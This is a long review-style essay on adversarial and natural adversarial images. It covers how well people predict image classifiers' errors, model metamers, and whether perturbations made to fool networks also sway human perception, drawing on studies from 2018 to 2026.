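*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 real photographs that classifiers mislabel, drawn from 200 ImageNet categories. DenseNet-121, a CNN, labels about 2% of them correctly, roughly 90 percentage points below its usual accuracy. The acuity argument is weaker here than for static, because no program has added faint changes to the photographs.

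Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, ran five experiments with photographs of this kind. In Experiment 1, ordinary people accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They might have done this just by spotting untypical pictures, so Experiments 2 to 4 tested whether people could also predict the wrong label, and they could. For example, a machine might label a beach umbrella made of straw as a broom. In all four experiments, people had to choose between two alternatives. In Experiment 5, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to the job of someone monitoring a machine, and people still anticipated the errors.

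These results extend the earlier findings from artificial patterns to ordinary photographs. In both examples above, anyone can see the cause of the error, the shadow or the straw. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) found that people are much worse at predicting the network's label when the correct label is one of the options.

For each of 30 categories, Folke and colleagues chose one photograph that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, one from the standard ImageNet collection that it mislabelled, and one from ImageNet-A that it also mislabelled. They had to drop one photograph, which left 89. People chose which of two labels the network had given. For the mislabelled photographs, the options were the network's label and the correct one. For the others, the options were the correct label and the label that the network most often confuses with it.

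The 160 participants formed four groups of 40. One group had no help, one saw heat maps, one saw example photographs, and one saw both. A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that counted most towards the network's answer. A program chose the examples by trying sets of four photographs, two for each label, until it found a set that taught a simplified copy of the network to give the network's answer with more than 80% probability. Folke and colleagues hoped that these examples would also teach people.

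They published their results as coefficients on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages for a typical participant and label, the coefficients give these rates of correct prediction:

| Help | ImageNet-A photographs, network wrong | Standard photographs, network wrong | Standard photographs, network right | All 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% | 50% |
| Heat maps | 49% | 44% | 95% | 63% |
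| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% | 52% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% | 58% |

People without help were right half the time, the rate expected from guessing, but they usually chose the label that fitted the picture. This gave the right prediction when the network was right and the wrong one when it was wrong. An earlier paper by the same group, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021), described this habit. People who are good at recognising objects expect a classifier to be good at it too, so they predict "barn" for a picture of a barn that the network labels "flagpole". This hypothesis also implies that familiarity with a category should help people predict the network's correct answers but make them worse at predicting its mistakes.

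People chose the correct label for 97% of the photographs that the network got right, but for only about 74% of those it got wrong. They may have sensed which pictures would mislead a network, as Nartker and colleagues found, or some of the network's wrong labels may have fitted the pictures fairly well. Either way, people's success at predicting errors depends heavily on whether the correct label is among the options. Agreement with the network in Zhou and Firestone's digit experiment would probably have fallen too if the original digit had been an option.

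Heat maps raised the prediction rate by 23 points on ImageNet-A photographs and lowered it by less than three points on photographs that the network labelled correctly. Examples raised the rate by about ten points on ImageNet-A photographs and lowered it by nine on the correctly labelled ones, so they mainly made people more suspicious in general. Folke and colleagues write that the gain from heat maps on ImageNet-A photographs was about four times the gain from examples, but their coefficients imply a ratio of a little over two. Even with heat maps, people predicted the network's errors no better than chance.

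Heat maps may help because many of these errors come from the background. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) examined 100 ImageNet-A photographs with ResNeXt-50, a CNN that labelled only 6% of them correctly. In about 70% of the mislabelled pictures, the heat map highlighted an area that did not overlap the object. For a stingray photograph that the network labelled "volcano", it highlighted the surroundings. Without the heat map, a person looking at the stingray would have little reason to guess "volcano".

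Other studies of heat maps have found a similar weakness with errors. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people predicted a classifier's output significantly more accurately with heat maps, but were still right only 60.7% of the time. They did worse than chance on the classifier's mistakes, predicting 46.9% correctly when it had wrongly reported an object and 36.7% when it had missed one. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that heat maps helped in some studies and made no difference or did harm in others. Some studies found that they helped only when the machine was right, and others only when it was wrong.

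People may predict a network's mistakes on ImageNet-A photographs about as well as its mistakes on standard photographs. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) used a similar task with 89 photographs, and its pilot work found no clear difference between the two. The first two columns of the table also show no clear difference for people who had no help.

In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2024) trained "mentor" networks to predict the errors of a "mentee" network. Mentors trained on the mentee's errors on slightly perturbed images could also predict its errors on ordinary photographs and on unfamiliar kinds of image. The mentee's errors therefore have learnable patterns, which fits Zhou and Firestone's suggestion that training might help people make such predictions.

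### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

People can predict a machine's errors by judging which pictures are hard to recognise only to the extent that the same pictures are hard for both. Researchers test this by having people and machines label the same images and comparing their mistakes. The usual measure, error consistency, reflects how much more often two observers are both right or both wrong on an image than their accuracies would produce by chance. If two observers each get 80% right and their errors are unrelated, they will still both succeed or both fail on 68% of the images, so only agreement above 68% counts.

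*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and networks on images with many kinds of distortion. For almost all the networks tested, two people were more consistent with each other than a person was with the network. One person's mistake on a distorted image also predicted another person's response better than it predicted any network's. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2025) found that even models that outperform people overall differ from them consistently in their errors.

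*Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026) tested people on photographs shown for between 8 and 267 milliseconds, giving them 800 milliseconds to touch one of eight categories. It concludes, as its title states, that the differences arise early, which makes them harder to attribute to deliberate reasoning that people add later. None of these studies asked people to predict a machine's answer, so they show how much intuition can contribute to such predictions but not how well people use it.

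### Pixel fragments

Networks can also label a photograph correctly from parts of it that mean little to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels from which a network would still give the same label. Their program blanks out the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, and repeats this until the whole picture is blank. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a set threshold, such as 99%.

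In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the average set was under 5% of a picture's 1,024 pixels. Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation", meaning that a network has strong evidence for a label in pixels that look meaningless to people. Every visible pixel comes from a real photograph, whereas the search that produced the fooling images generated its own colour values.

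They also had four volunteers each classify 100 photographs, ten from each category, which the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers saw all 100 with 5% of the pixels, then with 30% and finally with 50%, and had no example photographs to learn from. They were asked to name the object, and nobody asked them to think about a network. But the network's label was correct for every picture, so their scores also measure agreement with the network.

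| Viewer | Pixels visible | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People (an earlier estimate) | All | about 94% |
| Four volunteers | 50% | 68.2% |
| Four volunteers | 30% | 40.0% |
| Four volunteers | 5% | 19.2% |
| The ResNet-18 that chose the pixels | 5% | 94.8% |
| Another ResNet-18 with the same design | 5% | 25.8% |
| VGG-16 | 5% | 27.5% |

The volunteers' 19.2% accuracy is above the 10% expected from guessing. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped, since blue pixels point to an airplane, a ship or a bird. Only four people took part, but the gap between 19% and 95% is far too large to be explained by the choice of volunteers.

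A second ResNet-18, which differed from the first only in its random starting values, labelled about a quarter of the fragments correctly. Although it had learned from the same photographs, it did only slightly better than four people who had never seen such fragments. The comparison is rough because the networks were scored on the full test set and the people on 100 selected pictures, but the second network also missed most of what the volunteers missed.

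Carter and colleagues argue that the fragments nevertheless contain real information about the categories. New ResNet-18 networks that they trained only on 5% fragments labelled about 95% of unseen fragments correctly, and networks of other designs did nearly as well. But the original network's confidence in its own label determined which pixels remained in each picture, so their positions could work as a code for that label, which weakens this evidence. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels, which can't carry such a code, reached only about 51%. That is still far more than the volunteers managed, though the networks had trained on thousands of fragments and the volunteers had no such training.

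On the larger ImageNet photographs, Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to stay at least 90% confident, and many of these pixels were near the edge of the picture. They included the rim of the plate and the table for a pizza, bamboo for a giant panda, and pieces of sky for a traffic light. Carter and colleagues did not test people on these fragments. A person who recognised the bamboo might well guess "giant panda", but a patch of sky would suit almost any outdoor label. Some fragments that look meaningless may therefore contain cues that people could use if they knew where to look.

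### Images matched to a photograph inside the network

A fooling image only has to produce high confidence at the network's output, so its effect on earlier layers may be unlike that of any photograph. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ruled this out for a new kind of image by also matching the activity inside the network to that produced by a photograph.

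In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light because both have the same effect on the eye. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces almost the same response at a chosen stage of a network.

The method records the network's activity A at that stage in response to a photograph, then starts from random noise and records its activity A′. The mismatch is

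‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

which is the size of the difference relative to the size of the original activity. The program adjusts the noise to reduce the mismatch and repeats this 24,000 times without changing the network. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its activity was much closer to the photograph's than the activity of random pairs of photographs, and if the network gave both images the same label.

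Each later stage depends only on the output of the stage before it, so an image that matches a photograph at one stage also matches it at all later ones, including the output. A stage that averages two neighbouring pixels gives the same result for values of 2 and 8 as for 5 and 5, and no later stage can recover the difference. Early stages discard little information, so the matching images, or metamers, look much like the photograph. As losses add up, more varied images can match the same photograph. The question is whether people would still see the same object in them.

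Participants in an online experiment saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons such as "dog", "chair" or "truck". The 400 photographs covered the 16 categories equally, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory test of the same task, people labeled 89% of natural photographs correctly.

People's accuracy on metamers fell stage by stage and was close to guessing at the last stages, while the networks recognised the metamers as accurately as the photographs. This happened in all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on larger collections of images. People's wrong answers to the late-stage metamers showed no reliable pattern, so the images were not simply suggesting some other object. Similarly, late-stage metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words sounded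 like noise to people.

An unrecognisable late-stage metamer of a dog photograph is a fooling image by the usual definition, although the program that generated it never searched for high confidence. A network with the "unknown" output proposed by Bendale and Boult would probably still label it a dog, because the metamer's raw scores nearly match those of a real dog photograph.

The low scores are strong evidence in one respect, because the 16 categories are broad and mostly easy to tell apart. Feather and colleagues point out that people can score above chance on such a task even when the images are severely distorted. But the test was harder than Zhou and Firestone's in that their participants could study a picture for as long as they liked. It measures what people recognise at a glance, so it can't show whether someone with time and a short list of labels could work out the answer.

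### Which networks produce recognisable metamers

Feather and colleagues then looked for changes that would make metamers easier for people to recognise. Training without labels, on a task that requires different crops of the same photograph to produce similar activity, made little difference at the networks' late stages. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape, also made little difference there.

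Metamers from adversarially trained networks were reliably more recognisable than those from standard networks, and training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. A network's resistance to attack was a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were. The two were correlated across all the visual networks (ρ = 0.73), but mostly because the adversarially trained group was higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

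Two versions of AlexNet resisted perturbations equally well but differed in how recognisable their metamers were. One smooths its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other has a first block modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the smoothing version's metamers much better, particularly those from the middle stages. How well a network predicted brain activity also did not reliably indicate how recognisable its metamers were.

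Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the others. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, the other networks largely recognised the same metamers as people did. The researchers conclude that much of the gap between people and a network comes from that network's own quirks. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks, because it made metamers more recognisable to other networks as well as to people.

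This raises the possibility that each person has similar quirks. Nobody can generate metamers for a human brain in this way, because the method needs full access to a system's internal activity. If people do have such quirks, unrecognisable metamers would be normal in any recognition system and would not distinguish people from machines. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the quirks, so a recognition system need not have them. That makes the possibility less likely but doesn't exclude it, since it shows only that networks can have fewer quirks.

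A network that copied its input could not recognise anything, but it would pass the metamer test because its metamers would look just like the photographs. A network that fails may still share some computations with the brain, but it can't be a complete account of how people recognise objects.

### Metamers for several networks at once

If quirks make metamers unrecognisable, matching several networks at once should cancel some of those quirks out. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this with groups of three or four networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). Their program adjusts the image for one network, moves on to the next after ten steps, and cycles through the group for 40,000 steps in total. Menn and colleagues similarly averaged perturbations across networks.

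They scored each metamer by whether other networks, mostly outside the group, gave it the expected label. Average accuracy was 48% for metamers matched at an early stage, 55% at a middle stage and 42% at a late stage. In most earlier experiments, late-stage metamers had scored below 20%. The late-stage metamers of CNN groups were recognisable. Those of adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them.

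Lukas and colleagues did not run an experiment with people. They rely on their own impression of the pictures and on the finding that other networks recognise much the same metamers as people do. That finding came from metamers made for one network at a time, and it may not hold for images made to satisfy several. Fooling images that transferred between ten networks were no easier for people to read than others. In a test where networks classify each other's metamers, any cue the networks share would count as success, whether or not people use it.

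*MAME* (2026) uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search for metamers, instead of relying on other networks as stand-ins for human viewers.

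## Whether slight changes made to fool networks also sway people

A person who picks "milk can" for a photograph of a subway train may be reasoning about how a machine would label it and still see only a train. Other experiments ask people what they themselves see, and test whether a perturbation made for a network shifts their answers towards the network's wrong label. It often does, by anywhere from two percentage points to more than half of all answers, depending mainly on the kind of network that produced the perturbation.

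### Photographs shown for a fifteenth of a second

As with metamers, nobody can run the search for a perturbation on a brain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a perturbation that fools many networks might also fool people. They attacked ten CNNs at once and placed a "retinal layer" in front of each. Like the eye, this layer blurs a picture more the further a point lies from the centre of gaze, which kept the search from using detail that a viewer could not see.

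The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise, and pressed one of two buttons to label it, for example as a cat or a dog. Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. People with more time label almost every photograph correctly, so a perturbation would have few errors to influence. The short exposure also limits feedback between brain areas, and these networks have no such feedback.

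Each colour value could change by up to 32 of its 255 levels, which is visible, but Elsayed and colleagues judged it too little to change what the picture shows. For comparison, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the photograph. The upright perturbations worked on 57% to 89% of photographs on two networks outside the original ten. The flipped ones worked on at most 1.5%.

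People made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one too. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) republished the experiment as their first in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the increase at four to nine percentage points (95% confidence interval). Most participants did more than one pair of categories, which gave 91 sets of answers. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them.

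In another condition, both answers were wrong. A participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of categories, people chose the targeted label reliably more than half the time, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. This is better evidence than the extra errors, because noise that only made the airplane harder to recognise would not lead people to choose "dog" over "cat". The bias was reliable when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

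The upright perturbation may have caused extra errors simply by covering the parts of a photograph that distinguish a cat from a dog, which the flipped one mostly misses. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people the cat and dog task without a time limit, and the error rate was still higher with the upright version (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%). They accept that covering may explain some of the original effect. Their result also weakens the 2018 conclusion that these images fool only people in a hurry. That conclusion was based on informal viewing and an email survey of 13 people about one picture of a spider.

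### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, leaving the images on the screen until people answered. Under those conditions, people normally answer based on the object in the photograph, so the researchers showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, with different perturbations, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat.

| Experiment | The two versions | Question | People | Bias above 50% (95% interval) |
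|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like for networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks, which is more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

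(The cat and omelette stand for several categories and many photographs.)

The perturbations came from six networks together, and no colour value changed by more than 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The bias grew with the limit but was reliable even at two levels, where people in Experiment 4 chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time. Each person made 96 real choices. If a quarter of them were at the two-level limit, people chose that version about 12.5 times out of 24, compared with 12 for guessing. Such a small difference is detectable only because there were many participants.

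The Luce choice rule shows why the original object drops out. Suppose that the omelette resembles a cat to some small degree b, and that the perturbation multiplies this by r. The probability of choosing the perturbed version over an otherwise equal one is

rb / (rb + b) = r / (r + 1)

The b cancels, so the choice depends only on the difference between the two versions. A rate of 52% corresponds to an r of about 1.08, so one version looks about 8% more cat-like than the other.

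For the same reason, the design cannot show how cat-like either version looks. An omelette hardly resembles a cat, and it would still hardly resemble one if it looked 8% more cat-like. People also made few errors when they had to name a single perturbed picture, even with perturbations of 16 levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) later wrote for general readers, in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

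Each of the three experiments has a weakness that another one avoids. In Experiment 2, a perturbation might make a cat more cat-like by sharpening the photograph. Mirroring the perturbation in Experiment 3 keeps its strength the same, but the unmirrored version looked more distorted, and people might have chosen the more distorted picture. A further control experiment found that they did not. Experiment 4 addresses both problems, because someone who always preferred the sharper or the more distorted version would pick the same one for both questions and average 50%, whereas people's choices changed with the question. Its weakness is that "Which omelette is more cat-like?" is an odd question, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

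Shuffling the data removed the effects, and a few unusual photographs did not account for the result of Experiment 4. The instructions told participants that their answers would be compared with a machine's, which makes the task slightly more like guessing a machine's label. This is unlikely to have helped anyone with changes of two levels, because the versions look almost identical.

The networks poorly predicted which photographs would sway people most. Veerabadran and colleagues compared people's bias on each photograph with the bias of a network not used to make the perturbations. The correlations in the three experiments were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18. All were reliably above zero, but even the highest accounts for only about 8% of the variation between photographs.

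### Network types and edges

Veerabadran and colleagues next tested whether people notice perturbations from some networks more than others. They made one set with CNNs and another with transformers, which use an operation called self-attention to compare distant parts of a picture directly. Both kinds of network had learned from the same photographs and were about equally accurate. In a repeat of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time with the CNN perturbations and 52.5% with the transformer perturbations. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not quite significant.

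In Experiment 5, 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, one perturbed towards "cat" by CNNs and the other by transformers, with changes of up to 16 levels. They picked the transformers' version as more cat-like by a clear margin (95% interval 10 to 13 points).

The researchers attribute this result to shape. When an image had the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, the transformers classified it by shape 46.9% of the time and the CNNs 41.7%. The transformers' perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph. People tended to prefer whichever version had the stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

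This evidence is suggestive at best. Both versions in Experiment 5 aimed at the same category, so the researchers could not switch the category they asked about and check whether people's choices switched too. Someone who preferred whichever picture had more visible structure would have produced the same result without seeing any trace of a cat. The two sets of pictures did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast, so those do not explain the preference. The near-tie in the repeat of Experiment 4, where the researchers could switch the category, also suggests that any advantage for transformers is small.

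Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retinal layer in their 2018 method was important for influencing people, but Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliably strong gain from it.

### Two readings of the gap

At two levels, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network chose it 85.3% of the time. The comparison is fair in that neither the people nor that network had helped to make the perturbations. Some people will have answered without looking, which pulls their average towards 50%. But they would have to guess on about 94% of trials to bring a score of 85.3% down to 52%, and the researchers removed anyone who failed very easy test questions. Most of the gap must therefore be a real difference between people and networks.

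Dujmović and colleagues at the University of Bristol discussed the 2018 experiment in their own paper, before the pair experiments appeared. They accept that the effect exists and do not rule out a role for superficial or easily disturbed features in human recognition. But they consider the effect small, because human accuracy fell by less than 10 points while networks mislabelled the same pictures with high confidence. They see the result as consistent with their own finding that some adversarial images contain superficial features that influence people's guesses.

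Elsayed and colleagues wrote in 2018 of "remarkable similarities between failure cases of CNNs and human vision". The 2023 paper, by many of the same researchers, is more careful. It distinguishes the predominant signal in each picture, the original object, from the subordinate one, the perturbation. The subordinate signal decides the label a network gives, but only nudges people's choices in the same direction. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute this shared direction to people and networks both being sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They suggest that people resist better because they learn from richer experience and use vision for more than naming things. They add that typical networks barely represent the three-dimensional structure of a scene and lack the brain's feedback connections.

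The two groups hardly disagree about the facts. The pair experiments rule out the idea that small perturbations are meaningless noise to people, which a reader of the Bristol paper might have assumed. But they do not establish that people respond to anything subtler than the superficial features Dujmović and colleagues describe. If a perturbation towards "cat" made an omelette look very slightly furrier, and one towards "truck" made its edges slightly straighter, Experiment 4 would have the same result. For judging networks as models of human vision, the size of the gap between networks and people matters more than the direction they share, because a network that gives the perturbation so much more weight than people do will predict people's labels badly.

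*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a stricter test, the "crocodile conjecture", which holds that no tiny perturbation can make people see a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. A standard ResNet-50 makes that mistake when no colour value changes by more than 1% of its range, or about 2.5 levels. The paper acknowledges that the conjecture is unproven, and it excludes pictures that are hard or ambiguous. The two-level result does not contradict the conjecture, because people still saw an omelette.

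### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The perturbations discussed so far came mainly from networks with ordinary training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained versions. They measured the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, with each value running from 0 to 1. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people's answers stay stable under random noise of up to about 30.

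A size of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per colour value. This is larger than the changes in most of the pair experiments, where changing every value by the full 16 levels would give a size of 24. The 2018 perturbations could be larger, with a size of up to 49 if every value changed by 32 levels.

The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine categories, including dog, frog, crab and insect. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on their answers. With size 30 perturbations from the best adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original object. When the perturbation was designed to suggest a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph from the target category, limited to the same size, had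 no effect, so the network's perturbations were a much more efficient way to change people's answers.

The networks had the same design and the perturbations had the same size limit, so the difference must come from training. An ordinary network changes its label after faint, scattered changes that mean nothing to a viewer. An adversarially trained network has learned to ignore most of those, so the search for a perturbation probably has to produce something that looks like the target. The same kind of training made metamers easier for people to recognise.

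Gaziv and colleagues found that the effect hardly changed across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on people being rushed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* likewise reports that common attacks fool people who have enough time to choose, in contrast to the 2018 findings.

When the search started from pure noise, people still chose the target category 70% of the time. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing fooling images made for an adversarially trained network, although people were naming what they saw, not guessing the network's label. People did no better than chance with the static that Dujmović and colleagues made for AlexNet and ResNet-18, so whether people can read such an image depends heavily on the network it was made for. Even with the adversarially trained network, Gaziv and colleagues say,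 the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

It is less clear that anyone in these experiments was fooled. Elsayed and colleagues assumed that small perturbations do not change what a picture shows, so they counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label of the original photograph. That assumption looks doubtful when most people see a dog in the altered picture, and the people and the network may both be right. In that case, the result is good evidence that people and the network agree on what a dog looks like, but weaker evidence that they share a flaw.

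Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as "wormholes", short routes from a picture of one thing to a very different perception. They are short compared with the distance between photographs, but longer than the crocodile conjecture allows. The conjecture's 1% limit corresponds to a size of about 4, while perturbations made with the best network had to reach a size of 9 before one answer in ten named the target. To have the same effect, perturbations had to be about twice as strong for people as for a second network of the same kind. The researchers do not claim that every picture has a route to every category, and the 60% success rate suggests that some pictures lack a route to some categories.

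### Work from 2025 and 2026

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) later looked for similar effects in the brain in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They recorded from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, and used a network to design nearly invisible changes to photographs that should raise activity at one recording site without affecting its neighbours. One site that fired 54 to 294 spikes per second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones. The network predicted fairly well which changes in activity would be easiest to produce, but overestimated their size. The experiment shows that slight changes to an image can affect high-level visual activity, but not that they alter what an animal sees, because the monkeys only had to look at the screen.

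*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used existing brain scans of people looking at natural scenes, focusing on areas that respond to faces, bodies or places. It concludes that models built on adversarially trained networks react to tiny perturbations in brain-like ways, while models built on standard networks do not. This matches the split that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found in people's answers, but it concerns models fitted to brain scans. The paper notes that nobody knows how targeted noise affects actual brain responses.

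An average bias also hides differences between people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that lie between two categories for networks, such as 3 and 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits.

Wei and colleagues then adjusted networks to imitate individual participants and generated new digits intended to make two particular people disagree. The new digits raised the rate at which the two people split between the intended digits by only about three percentage points. When they did split, each person chose the digit meant for them about 12 percentage points more often than with the general set. These results do not bear on the crocodile conjecture, because the images were ambiguous rather than slightly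 changed versions of clear ones. They do show that a network can learn, from a few hundred answers, some of what distinguishes one viewer from others.

Reznik and colleagues tested how far the agreement between people and adversarially trained networks extends, using generated pictures that could differ from a photograph by more than small changes. Two people made the same choice about a picture 81.3% of the time. The 17 networks not used to make the pictures matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average. Networks that resisted perturbations better did not match people's choices more often.

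Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly controls a network's answers only close to natural photographs. Perturbations designed with such a network may therefore sway people, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found, even though many of the network's boundaries between categories differ from people's.

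## What agreement can show about the features networks use

When a person and a network give an image the same label, they may be using different features. Their agreement is stronger evidence of shared features when they would rarely agree if they used different ones.

A hypothetical example shows how much the foils matter. Suppose people who use the network's features match its label 95% of the time with any foils, while people who share only its response to colour match it 75% of the time against one random foil and 30% of the time against three competitive ones. A match against the random foil then raises the odds of shared features by a factor of only about 1.3 (95/75). A match against the competitive foils raises them by a factor of about 3.2, and a miss divides them by 14. In the experiment with competitive foils, more than two-thirds of the answers were misses.

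### Guessing a mistake and making one

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* separates several hypotheses that the eight original experiments do not distinguish. The most direct test of whether people and networks see alike would start with a photograph that both label correctly. Researchers would alter it until networks mislabelled it, then check whether people made the same mistake equally often. The post points out that no adversarial image could pass this test, because an altered photograph that also misled people would not count as adversarial.

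Fooling images avoid that problem, but if a picture plainly resembles the object the network names, agreement shows only that the network has learned what the object looks like, which its accuracy on photographs had already shown. The chain-link fence is uninformative for this reason. The useful images are those that people would not name unprompted but label as the network does when given a choice of labels, preferably all those the network can use.

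In most of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people guessed how the machine had labeled an image rather than reporting what they saw. Someone can notice the speckles that make a 4 resemble a 7, and so work out what misled the machine, while still seeing a 4. Similarly, people who search static for a robin may find a trace of one without seeing a robin.

Experiment 3b, in which participants weren't told about a machine, comes closest to the useful case. But they still had to pick a label, and they could do that even if they saw only stripes.

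Zhou and Firestone drew a conclusion about the features that people and machines use, or can use, to label an image. Their experiments support "can use" well, because people picked up on visible cues when a question directed them to look. To show that the same cues guide people and networks in ordinary recognition, an experimenter would have to change the cues, for example by recolouring the red stitches of the "baseball" picture, and show both versions to people and to the network. If people stopped choosing "baseball" while the network's confidence held, or the other way round, the two had been relying on different features. Nguyen and colleagues removed repeated elements by hand and saw the network's confidence drop a little, but they did not test people for comparison.

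### What disagreement can show

Dujmović and colleagues conclude instead that people and current networks categorise objects "in fundamentally different ways". They argue that a network can use the features in a fooling image to pick one label out of 1,000, while people can only narrow the choice to a group of labels. They attribute the difference partly to features that networks pick up and people ignore. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with a single added pixel that indicated the category. The networks relied on that pixel and ignored the rest of the picture, whereas people tend to rely on shape.

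Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between people and networks over adversarial images does not by itself show that the two use different features, because similar networks also disagree about many of these images. Their reviewers asked whether all people categorise images the same way, and whether all networks do. The reviewers wanted a clear criterion, under which networks would have to differ less from each other than from people.

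Networks meet that criterion on the 20 images of Experiment 5, which the researchers picked for agreement between networks, but AlexNet and GoogLeNet usually disagree about each other's fooling images. Mistakes on images that nobody selected for agreement allow a fairer comparison. On distorted images, people's mistakes resemble other people's more than they resemble a network's, which supports the Bristol conclusion better than the fooling images do.

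The reviewers also suggested that people and networks may categorise most images alike. On this view, fooling images are edge cases that exist because nobody has yet built a network that can detect attempts to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues rejected this because networks are highly confident about these images, each label has countless fooling images, and networks of many designs can be fooled.

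The first reason does not help, because a network that can't recognise a trick would also be confident. The second does not help either, because even countless images can be a tiny share of those a network receives. The third is stronger, because it rules out a quirk of one design. After the review, they limited their claim to current architectures.

The Bristol view would be hard to defend if people reliably chose the machine label over equally plausible alternatives. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo came close to this result with adversarially trained networks, whose perturbations often led people to choose the target category over the original object. The claim of a fundamental difference is therefore easiest to defend for networks with ordinary training.

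### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

A snakeskin shoe can resemble a snake without anyone mistaking it for one. Zhou and Firestone point out that a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot distinguish between resembling an object and appearing to be one. When it labels a golden blob "bagel", that may mean only that the blob resembles a bagel more than it resembles anything else on the list, and a person who had to choose might agree.

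If the only problem were that the list lacked a suitable label, the network's internal activity would have to differ between the blob and a photograph of a bagel, so that an extra label could capture the difference. The evidence on this is mixed. AlexNet learned to use an extra label for fooling images, though it may have learned to detect the drawing style of the program that made them. LeNet did not learn to use the extra label. Metamers are harder to separate with an extra label because they produce almost the same activity in a network's late stages as the originals they are matched to.

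The human data also limit the claim. If the pictures looked more like their machine labels than like anything else, people choosing from a long list should pick those labels most often. On average, the machine label ranked ninth out of 48. The images do look like their labels in the modest sense Zhou and Firestone describe, in that the bagel picture looks more like a bagel than like a baseball or a roof.

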